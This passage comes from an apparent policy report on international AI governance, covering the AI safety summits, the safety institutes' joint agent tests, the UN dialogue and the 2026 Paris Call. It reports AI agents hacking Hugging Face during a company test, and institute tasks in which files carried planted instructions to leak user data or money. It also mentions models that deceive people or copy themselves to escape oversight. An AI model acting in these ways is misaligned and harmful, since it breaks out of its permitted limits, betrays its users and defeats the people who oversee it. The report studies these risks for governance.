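A country qualifies for the exemption if, among other conditions, it has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a minimum tax of at least 15% on a substantial part of large companies' income, and a tax on their foreign profits. The exemption does not name the United States, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* reports that it was the only country on the list when the package came out, and that China, India and Brazil may ask for the same treatment. The forum will consider further requests in 2027 and 2028, and has promised to review the effects by 2029.

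American companies still owe the taxes that other countries charge on profits made there. In the example, if A is the United States and B has adopted the rules, B still collects €15 million. If B has not adopted them, neither A's headquarters rule nor the backstop in C and D recovers the missing €10 million, although the United States may collect some of it under its own tax on foreign profits.

The exemption therefore weakens B's reason to take part. Suppose an American and a German company each earn €100 million in profit in B and pay 5% tax on it. If B keeps its 15% minimum tax, it collects an extra €20 million. If it repeals the minimum tax, Germany collects €10 million from the German company, but the American company may keep much of its €10 million, which could persuade it to stay or expand. B cannot easily offer this advantage to American companies alone, because the other governments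 will not recognise a minimum tax that discriminates between companies.

Members can also give more tax breaks under the new package. Certain incentives now count as tax paid, up to 5.5% of a company's payroll or depreciation costs, whichever is higher. A factory with a payroll of €40 million and lower depreciation could receive €2.2 million a year in these incentives. On profits of €100 million, its actual tax could then fall to €12.8 million without any other country collecting the difference.

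Milin and Georges, writing for a coalition that campaigns against tax havens, prefer the compromise to abandoning the tax (*The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*). Vella (2025), an Oxford law professor, had already called the reform's impact mixed and argued that countries still have destabilising incentives to compete over where companies locate their profits.

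The system has held together so far. By September 2026, Trump had dropped the threat of retaliation and several more countries were putting the rules into effect, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Cui was right that the headquarters rule and the backstop were weak points, at least where the United States was concerned. But the taxes that host countries charge have survived, although he had expected them to lose their purpose once headquarters countries pulled out. They may still lose it if more large economies obtain the exemption.

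### When a penalty works

| Target | Dependence on members' markets | Power to retaliate | Members' unity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grey-listed countries | High | Very little | High | Most pass the laws, but enforcement is often weak |
| Iran and North Korea | Low after years of sanctions | Little in finance | High | Still on the black list |
| Russia | Much reduced since 2022 | Considerable | Low | Suspended from FATF but not on the black list |
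| Ireland | High | Little | High once the EU had agreed | Adopted the 15% rate |
| United States | High, but mutual | Very high | Low under threat | Exempt from two of the three rules |

A penalty works only if its target has something to lose. Iran and North Korea do so little legitimate business with foreign banks that a worse listing can hardly hurt them, whereas a small country that wants foreign loans has a strong reason to comply. A coalition therefore has the most influence over countries that already trade and bank with its members, which may not be the countries that cause most of the problem.

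A country's dependence on a coalition's members is not enough to make it comply if the members depend on it just as much. European governments could put pressure on the United States because American companies earn large profits in Europe. But European investors had even more at stake in the United States, and the US government was willing to put their investments at risk. A coalition on AI safety would face the same country, which has an even larger share of the AI industry.

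A few countries can enforce the backstop, since they can collect all the missing tax from any company that operates there, but withstanding retaliation takes more unity. Section 899 would have applied only to countries that kept the backstop or other taxes the US government considered unfair, so each government could protect its own investors by giving way. Those that held out would have faced the retaliation with fewer allies. The members had no arrangement for sharing the cost of retaliation, and nothing in the minimum tax rules required them to defend one another.

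## AI safety summits and the UN dialogue on AI

The two widest forums on AI are the summits that Britain began in 2023 and the dialogue that the UN opened in 2026. Neither can bind anyone, and neither has anything like the FATF lists or the minimum tax. The summits grew from 28 countries to 90 signatories, while the UN invited all 193 of its members from the start. Comparing the texts gives a rough test of whether AI safety agreements get weaker as more governments sign them.

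### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China both signed. Together they have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to 2026 figures from a UN scientific panel reported by Brookings, so a fairly small group included nearly all of the frontier industry. But the signatories promised little beyond studying the risks together, developing their own policies and meeting again.

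The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced two texts, both reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described the dangers of AI more precisely than the Bletchley text. The ministers said that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit.

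That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its final statement did not include the proposals. The governments praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but the only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

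All three signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for rural development as endorsers. The declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". Most of the text is about access, skills and economic growth. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so nearly a quarter did not endorse even this text.

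| Text | Signatories | US | UK | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier models |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | None named |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Weapons, loss of human oversight, a plan for thresholds |
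| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None named |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | None named |

These are the signatories on the original or official lists. New Zealand joined the Bletchley text in October 2024. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives the Paris total as 64.

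### Did wider attendance weaken the texts?

From Seoul to New Delhi, the number of signatories more than tripled and the language on severe risks disappeared. The first change could have caused the second, because most of the new signatories have no frontier developers and may care more about getting access to AI than about restraining companies in California. The UN found some evidence of this when it consulted governments, companies and civil society before its own dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

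But the texts also changed over time, and several comparisons suggest that group size was not the main cause. In Seoul, the 27 ministers were far more specific about severe risks than the ten leaders had been a day earlier. Ministers usually write in more detail than leaders, so this does not prove that larger groups are bolder, but it does show that 27 governments could agree on strong language.

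The G7 is better evidence because its membership did not change, so wider attendance cannot explain the shift in its statements on AI. In 2023 its seven members agreed a code of conduct in which they asked developers to test for dangers such as models that copy themselves. Two years later, their leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

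A change in US policy explains more. The Biden administration had promoted AI safety abroad, and in 2024 it introduced a General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that all 193 members supported. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately say why it refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which left out safety.

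British policy changed too, although the government gave a different reason for not signing in Paris. A spokesperson complained that the declaration contained little on global governance. That objection is hard to reconcile with Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi, where the text had even less on the subject. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington in Paris, which would account for both decisions.

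The American change cannot be the whole explanation, because France was planning a summit with a different emphasis well before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose AI models, partly, Kraus suggests, to protect the French company Mistral. India, the next host, was also free to build its summit around development. Each host had much influence over the agenda, and the later hosts wanted investment and access more than limits on frontier models.

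Governments that led in AI, or hoped to, had therefore become less interested in safety rules. This probably weakened the texts more than wider attendance did, though attendance may also have contributed. Drafts showing which governments removed which sentences would be much better evidence than the final texts. The G7's record is discouraging for small coalitions, since its seven like-minded members dropped the subject as readily as a group of 90 did.

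### The network of AI safety institutes

The summits also produced a smaller and more technical group. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. At Seoul, the ten leaders and the EU said they wanted to link such bodies in an international network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco six months later, on 21 November 2024. Its founding members, which did not include China, were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

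The institutes agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They had tried a joint test before the launch. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a "proof-of-concept" on a single model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. A second exercise in February 2025 covered ten languages and cybersecurity.

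The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes assembled 158 tasks in English, mostly from public collections, and translated them into eight other languages. They gave each agent simulated tools so that it could not do real damage. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and a safe agent would refuse. In others, the request was harmless, but a file contained a planted instruction to send the user's private data or money to someone else. A safe agent would ignore that instruction and finish the task.

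Two other AI models judged whether the agents had passed, and people then checked the verdicts. The institutes recorded how often people disagreed with the AI judges, because automated judging is much cheaper but useful only if it is accurate. Britain led a separate set of tests on cybersecurity.

Seah and colleagues identify the tested models only by letter, and say they aimed to improve testing methods, not to measure the models. The exercise therefore put no pressure on any developer. Unlike FATF, the institutes do not grade countries, and they do not publicly name the companies whose models do badly.

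Even in a group of ten, a few members made most of the decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the documented role of every institute in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya, the only African member, moved from checking answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten of the fraud tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running one either, so lack of money does not fully explain Kenya's role. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

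This division of work may affect the quality of the tests. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not in the network, and Kenya had no control over how its own tasks were scored. The people best able to notice the judges' errors had the least influence over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors.

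The United States did not take part in the third exercise. By then, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American center's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego also dropped "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

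The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The timing suggests that members also wanted a name the Trump administration could accept, though there is no direct evidence of this. If so, they conceded a word in the name and kept the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, in the network. Members had always worked mainly on testing methods, so the new name describes their work fairly well.

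The network started quickly, publishing three exercises in eight months, but Adan and colleagues found no later joint test by November 2026. In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full capabilities. The last of these matters because a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Governments would need to agree on methods like these before they could enforce a common safety standard, much as members of a carbon club would need to agree on how to measure emissions. Twenty months after its launch, however, the network still had the same ten members, and its guide was voluntary.

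### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN took nearly two years to get from promising a dialogue on AI to holding its first meeting, compared with six months for the institutes' network. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

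The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel can assess evidence but cannot set rules. In its first report, it warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It estimated that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's findings.

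In this case, a body with worldwide membership did address severe risk, but its members are experts who did not have to negotiate each sentence on behalf of a government.

Governments at the Dialogue discussed AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attended, and had contributed to more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global system to govern AI. The EU warned against a race to the bottom, while the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

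The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its first year mainly produced consultations and discussion. Experts at a private meeting organised by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies two weeks later were divided about its value. Several thought it had given governments in poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, but others found the discussion abstract. They were sceptical that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

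### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state. It has only 15 members, so it also shows what a small group can do when some members have a veto. France, which held the presidency, called a high-level meeting on AI for 23 September 2026. The speakers included Bengio and the heads of three American AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

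According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems that let states verify each other's compliance.

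Governments were further apart than the experts. France urged countries to write common rules under the UN, and China called for cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises the American position as a rejection of international AI controls.

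The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so binding rules had little chance, and the meeting ended as a debate. Although the Council has 15 members rather than the UN's 193, the main obstacle was still the position of one or two powerful states. Governments that wanted to go further could only issue statements outside the Council, as several groups of leaders did that autumn.

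### Who has a seat, and who has a frontier developer

The best-known argument for a universal forum comes from the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose experts Guterres appointed. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the OECD and G20 principles. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The report found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

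People in those 118 countries use the same AI models as everyone else and face the same risk of cyberattacks or engineered diseases. The advisory body argued that they should have a say in rules that affect them. Including them could also help institutes find dangers they may otherwise miss in unfamiliar languages and countries, as the trouble with the AI judges in the joint tests suggests. A government that helped write a rule may also be more willing to enforce it. That would matter for the ban on biological weapons that Amodei proposed, because someone could misuse an AI model in any country.

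The figure somewhat exaggerates the exclusion. The G7 and the G20 have fixed memberships, so most countries could not have joined those initiatives whatever their policy on AI. Participants in most of the seven initiatives only endorsed general principles, so countries outside them missed few decisions with practical consequences.

A more basic reply is that very few states host a frontier developer. If the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, those two governments matter more to an agreement on testing frontier models than all the others combined. All 118 countries could sign a strict agreement without adding much to the number of models tested.

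Both arguments can be right, because they concern different decisions. Only a government with authority over a company can require it to test a model before release. But decisions about which harms to test for, which languages to use and how poorer countries get access to the technology affect everyone. The 118 countries have a much stronger claim to take part in those decisions, though the network's experience with Kenya suggests that taking part would not by itself give them much control over the results.

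More African countries signed at the last two summits. Three signed at Bletchley, the same three signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, seven signed in Paris and twelve signed in New Delhi. Still, 103 of the UN's 193 members did not endorse the New Delhi text, and the governments that joined late did so after the discussion of severe risks had largely ended. The UN Dialogue gives every country a place, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

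## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of 2026

In autumn 2026, two groups of governments called for tighter control of frontier AI without waiting for the United States or China. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Seven weeks later, France brought governments and companies together to support the Paris Call for AI safety and security. These statements are the closest example on AI of a small coalition acting first. Twenty-four countries signed at least one, but five of the world's ten largest economies signed neither.

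| Signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call for Control | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
| Only the Paris Call | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

The first signatories of the Call for Control also included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

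### What Norway and Finland's group asked for

The leaders who signed in September were reacting to recent incidents in which AI systems got around safety tests and broke into real computer systems. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test OpenAI ran that summer.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of Finland, makes three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable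 verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The signatories did not bind themselves to any of this. They asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and none of the 20 promised to do so. They addressed the request for an institution to the whole UN membership, so the small coalition was lobbying the universal forum rather than replacing it. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

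Sources differ on how many countries signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the published names. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries a day later, and Aguirre gives 22. They may have been counting people, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Another country could also have joined overnight, because the statement remained open to other leaders.

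Britain, France, Japan, India and the two superpowers were missing from the list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* adds South Korea. The article also cautions that a government may be absent without opposing the idea. That caution was sensible, because Britain, France and Japan all signed the Paris Call in November.

### Nine states and probably ten companies

French President Emmanuel Macron held the Paris meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part in person or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Brad Smith of Microsoft. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined the discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

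The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Press reports on 10 November named the same six. But the list was still growing, according to the Canadian page, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so nine is the better figure.

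Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A tenth, the Japanese company Sakana AI, is only on the Canadian list. The Dutch government may have left it out by mistake, as press reports that day also counted ten. Canada also lists four civil-society signatories, including Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero.

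The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "verification" to this list. The addition makes little practical difference because the word appears in a summary of the day's discussions, not in the commitments.

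### Who promised what in Paris

The Paris Call has three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and incident reporting. How much each one asks of a signatory depends on the verb.

| Subject | Who is bound | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Governments, researchers and developers | "committed to establishing" |
| Publishing test findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" |
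| Following national safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" |
| Disclosing what models can do, their limits and known risks | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Frontier developers | commit to "support" it "where appropriate" |
| Being able to shut models down | Frontier developers | "commit to implement" |
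| Removal of safeguards from models | Frontier developers | "acknowledge the risk" |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" |
| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" |

The first commitment covers misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the danger of people losing control of a model. The signatories want common technical standards and a public repository of test results and methods. They expect existing groups, including the network of AI safety institutes, to help make results comparable. They gave no date for the framework or the repository.

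In the second, the promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards applies only to standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, although it sounds like the toughest promise in the document. A developer in a country with no such standards has nothing to comply with at home. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the home authority is the US government, which did not sign.

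The wording on independent evaluation is also weak. Developers will support such evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives outside testers a week with each major model could keep this promise without changing anything. It could also decide that a less risky model needs no outside test.

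The promise to be able to shut models down is more substantial. It applies during training and when a company uses a model internally, whereas the Call for Control asked only for testing before release. This matters because the Hugging Face hack happened during a test. However, the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models that other people download and run. The developers acknowledge that people can strip the safeguards from these copies, but they do not promise any particular response.

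The third commitment begins with all the signatories "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details they only recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing information about them promptly and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No company has to report a given kind of incident to a given body within a fixed time. Governments make the clearest promise in this part, which is to give employees and others a confidential way to report serious risks without retaliation.

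The September request called for "mandatory" testing and an international institution. In the November text, developers would support testing where appropriate, and the signatories would explore the usefulness of a mechanism. The presence of the companies may be one reason for the change, since few firms would sign a text that made outside testing compulsory for them. But the November signatories also included Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September request and may have wanted softer language whatever the companies thought. Only earlier drafts could show which explanation is right.

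Both texts are more specific about risk than the New Delhi Declaration. They restore much of the language on severe dangers from the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024, but not its plan for thresholds.

### How close they come to ten large economies

At 2025 exchange rates, the ten largest economies were the United States, China, Germany, Japan, India, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Russia and Canada, with Brazil almost level with Canada. The shares of world output below are rough calculations at the same rates.

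| Group | Members among the ten largest | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control (20 countries) | Germany and Canada | About 15% |
| Paris Call, as first reported (6) | France and Canada | About 7% |
| Paris Call, Dutch list (9) | Japan, the United Kingdom, France and Canada | About 14% |
| Countries that signed either (24) | The five countries above | About 25% |
| The ten largest economies | All ten | About 67% |

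The three late additions to the Paris Call doubled its share of world output, almost entirely because of Japan and Britain. Even so, the two groups together produce well under half as much as the ten largest economies. The United States and China alone account for over 40% of world output.

The Call for Control's share would rise to about a quarter if von der Leyen's signature counted for the whole EU. Her signature matters somewhat because the Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. But she could not commit France or Italy to the new measures in the Call, and neither had signed it at the launch.

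The gap is wider for AI itself. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all headquartered in the United States. The Paris signatories have their own developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, but these are not among the leaders. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London. British law therefore applies to some of the people who build frontier models, although Google itself did not sign.

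Both groups are the kind of middle-power coalition Carney described at Davos, and he signed both statements. They do not meet Naím's test because they do not include the United States and China.

### Company signatures in place of governments

The home governments of the three leading developers did not sign the Paris Call, but two of the developers did. The best argument for including companies is that they test models, disclose dangers and stop training runs. A treaty on frontier AI would ask governments to make companies do these things. If the companies agree to do them anyway, the US government's absence matters less.

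This argument is strongest for commitments that are easy to keep. Publishing a model's known risks in a standard format takes little effort, and a company's employees, customers and competitors can see whether it has done so, so concern for its reputation may be enough to make it comply. A company that publicly accepted independent evaluation by signing in Paris may also find it harder to oppose a later law that requires it.

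This argument is much less convincing when safety is expensive. Suppose a test suggests that a new model might escape its developers' control, and OpenAI pauses training for three months. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers have promised nothing in Paris, so they can use those months to catch up or pull ahead. Companies therefore have the same incentive to free ride as countries, and can withdraw from a declaration even more easily than countries can leave a treaty.

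Some of the other signatures add little, because the most detailed duties fall on "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories did not define. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, could reasonably say that most of these duties do not apply to them.

In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) points out that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments or how effective they can be without the United States and China. The signatories created no body to check whether companies keep their promises and set no penalty for breaking them.

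### What the critics wanted

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, said the Paris Call was weak because it contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit would state what a developer must do when a test gives a particular result. For example, developers might agree to stop training any model that can copy itself to outside computers without permission. Under the Paris text, developers promise to have the means to stop a model, but each company decides when the danger is great enough to use them. If two companies got the same alarming result, one could stop and the other could carry on without either breaking its promise.

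CeSIA has identified the most important omission, the lack of a common limit, since such a limit would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that has to pause would know that its competitors must do the same in the same situation. But this would help only if the main competitors had accepted the limit, and the coalition still lacks Google and every Chinese developer. A limit also needs an agreed way of measuring the danger, so the common evaluation framework is a reasonable place to start.

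The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, responded to the appeals of the UN week on 24 September. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to act immediately. He asked for four measures:

- licences that companies would have to obtain before developing a model and again before releasing it
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for their executives, when their systems cause significant harm
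- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI
- exclusion from a country's market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

The Paris Call is modest compared with the list Aguirre wrote before the Paris meeting. Liability is the only item on his list that clearly appears in the Call, and governments only recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The signatories agreed to no licences, no ban on a dangerous capability and no exclusion from their markets.

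Aguirre's demands do not depend on an international agreement. Any of the 24 governments could pass a licensing law for models sold in its own market, even if Washington objected. A small country that acted alone could lose access to models, because developers could stop selling there, so governments have good reason to act together. Neither statement commits them to do so. If the Call's signatories had promised to require testing by a certain date, they would have formed a coalition with obligations. Instead, they asked companies and the UN to act.

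### After the Paris meeting

Three days later, ministers from two of the Paris signatories, Britain and Norway, said they would explore closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two bodies would share good practice on security, testing and evaluation. The statement creates no legal obligations and does not mention the Paris Call. It builds on a partnership from December 2024, so the two countries might well have agreed to it without the Paris Call.

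In September, British prime minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting, Britain still intended to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes all ten of the largest economies, so Britain would have to negotiate with the United States, China and India, which signed neither statement. Because the G20 works by consensus, any of them could block an agreement.

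## US-led groups, China's AI organisation and the US-China talks

The United States and China signed neither of the autumn statements on frontier AI, but both have been building groups. The United States belongs to the G7 and leads Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. China has started an AI organisation meant to be open to any state. The two governments have also begun talks on AI. These groups include the states that matter most for frontier models, but they have mostly dealt with other subjects.

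### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7 began its Hiroshima AI process at a summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of October its members had agreed on eleven principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced models. Under the voluntary code, developers should test their models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code, which puts at most peer pressure on them.

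The G7 acted quickly, taking five months, and then sought wider support, as advocates of small coalitions recommend. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group, with about 50 members, for governments that supported the process. But supporting a voluntary code for companies requires almost nothing of a government, especially one with no frontier AI developer in its country. The Friends Group is therefore weak evidence that a small coalition can get other governments to accept real obligations.

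The G7 updated the reporting system in May 2026. According to Brookings, the leaders' texts from the summit in Évian, France, a month later did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that addresses chatbots and AI-generated abuse material. Their other discussions of AI covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

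At a closed lunch between company heads and the leaders at Évian on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic reportedly asked for a US-led coalition that would exclude China. Its members would cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models (rules about who may use them and how), on trade in chips and other critical components, and on countering the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Most of what is public about the proposal comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

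Accounts differ on who supported a US-led coalition. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) attributes the idea to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) names only Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and says that OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international testing forum. Altman's statement, which OpenAI gave to reporters, fits the second account better, because standards that exclude China would hardly meet his aim of a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing".

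Mark Carney was the only head of government reported to have agreed. According to CNBC's sources, he said the United States could take a leading role in setting standards. He would not comment publicly. The lunch ended without binding commitments.

Amodei's coalition would be a club in the strict sense, because members would get models and chips on terms unavailable to outsiders. His company and Google also compete with Chinese developers, which would give them a commercial reason to want China excluded. But the benefit of membership was already in doubt, because days earlier the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. European governments and Canada were trying to rely less on American technology companies, and some officials feared that Washington had a "kill switch". A government has little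 reason to accept common rules in return for access that the coalition's leader can suddenly withdraw.

### Pax Silica and its ten signatories

Seven countries founded Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) explains that the partnership covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and aims to make members less dependent on vulnerable suppliers. Ten more partners, including Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a second summit in June 2026. Brookings now counts 24 signatories, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

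On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, the United States and nine partners, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department's release names all nine partners, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, incorrectly gives the number as eight.

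| Signatory, November 2026 | Founded Pax Silica | Autumn statement on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Neither |
| Australia | Yes | Call for Control |
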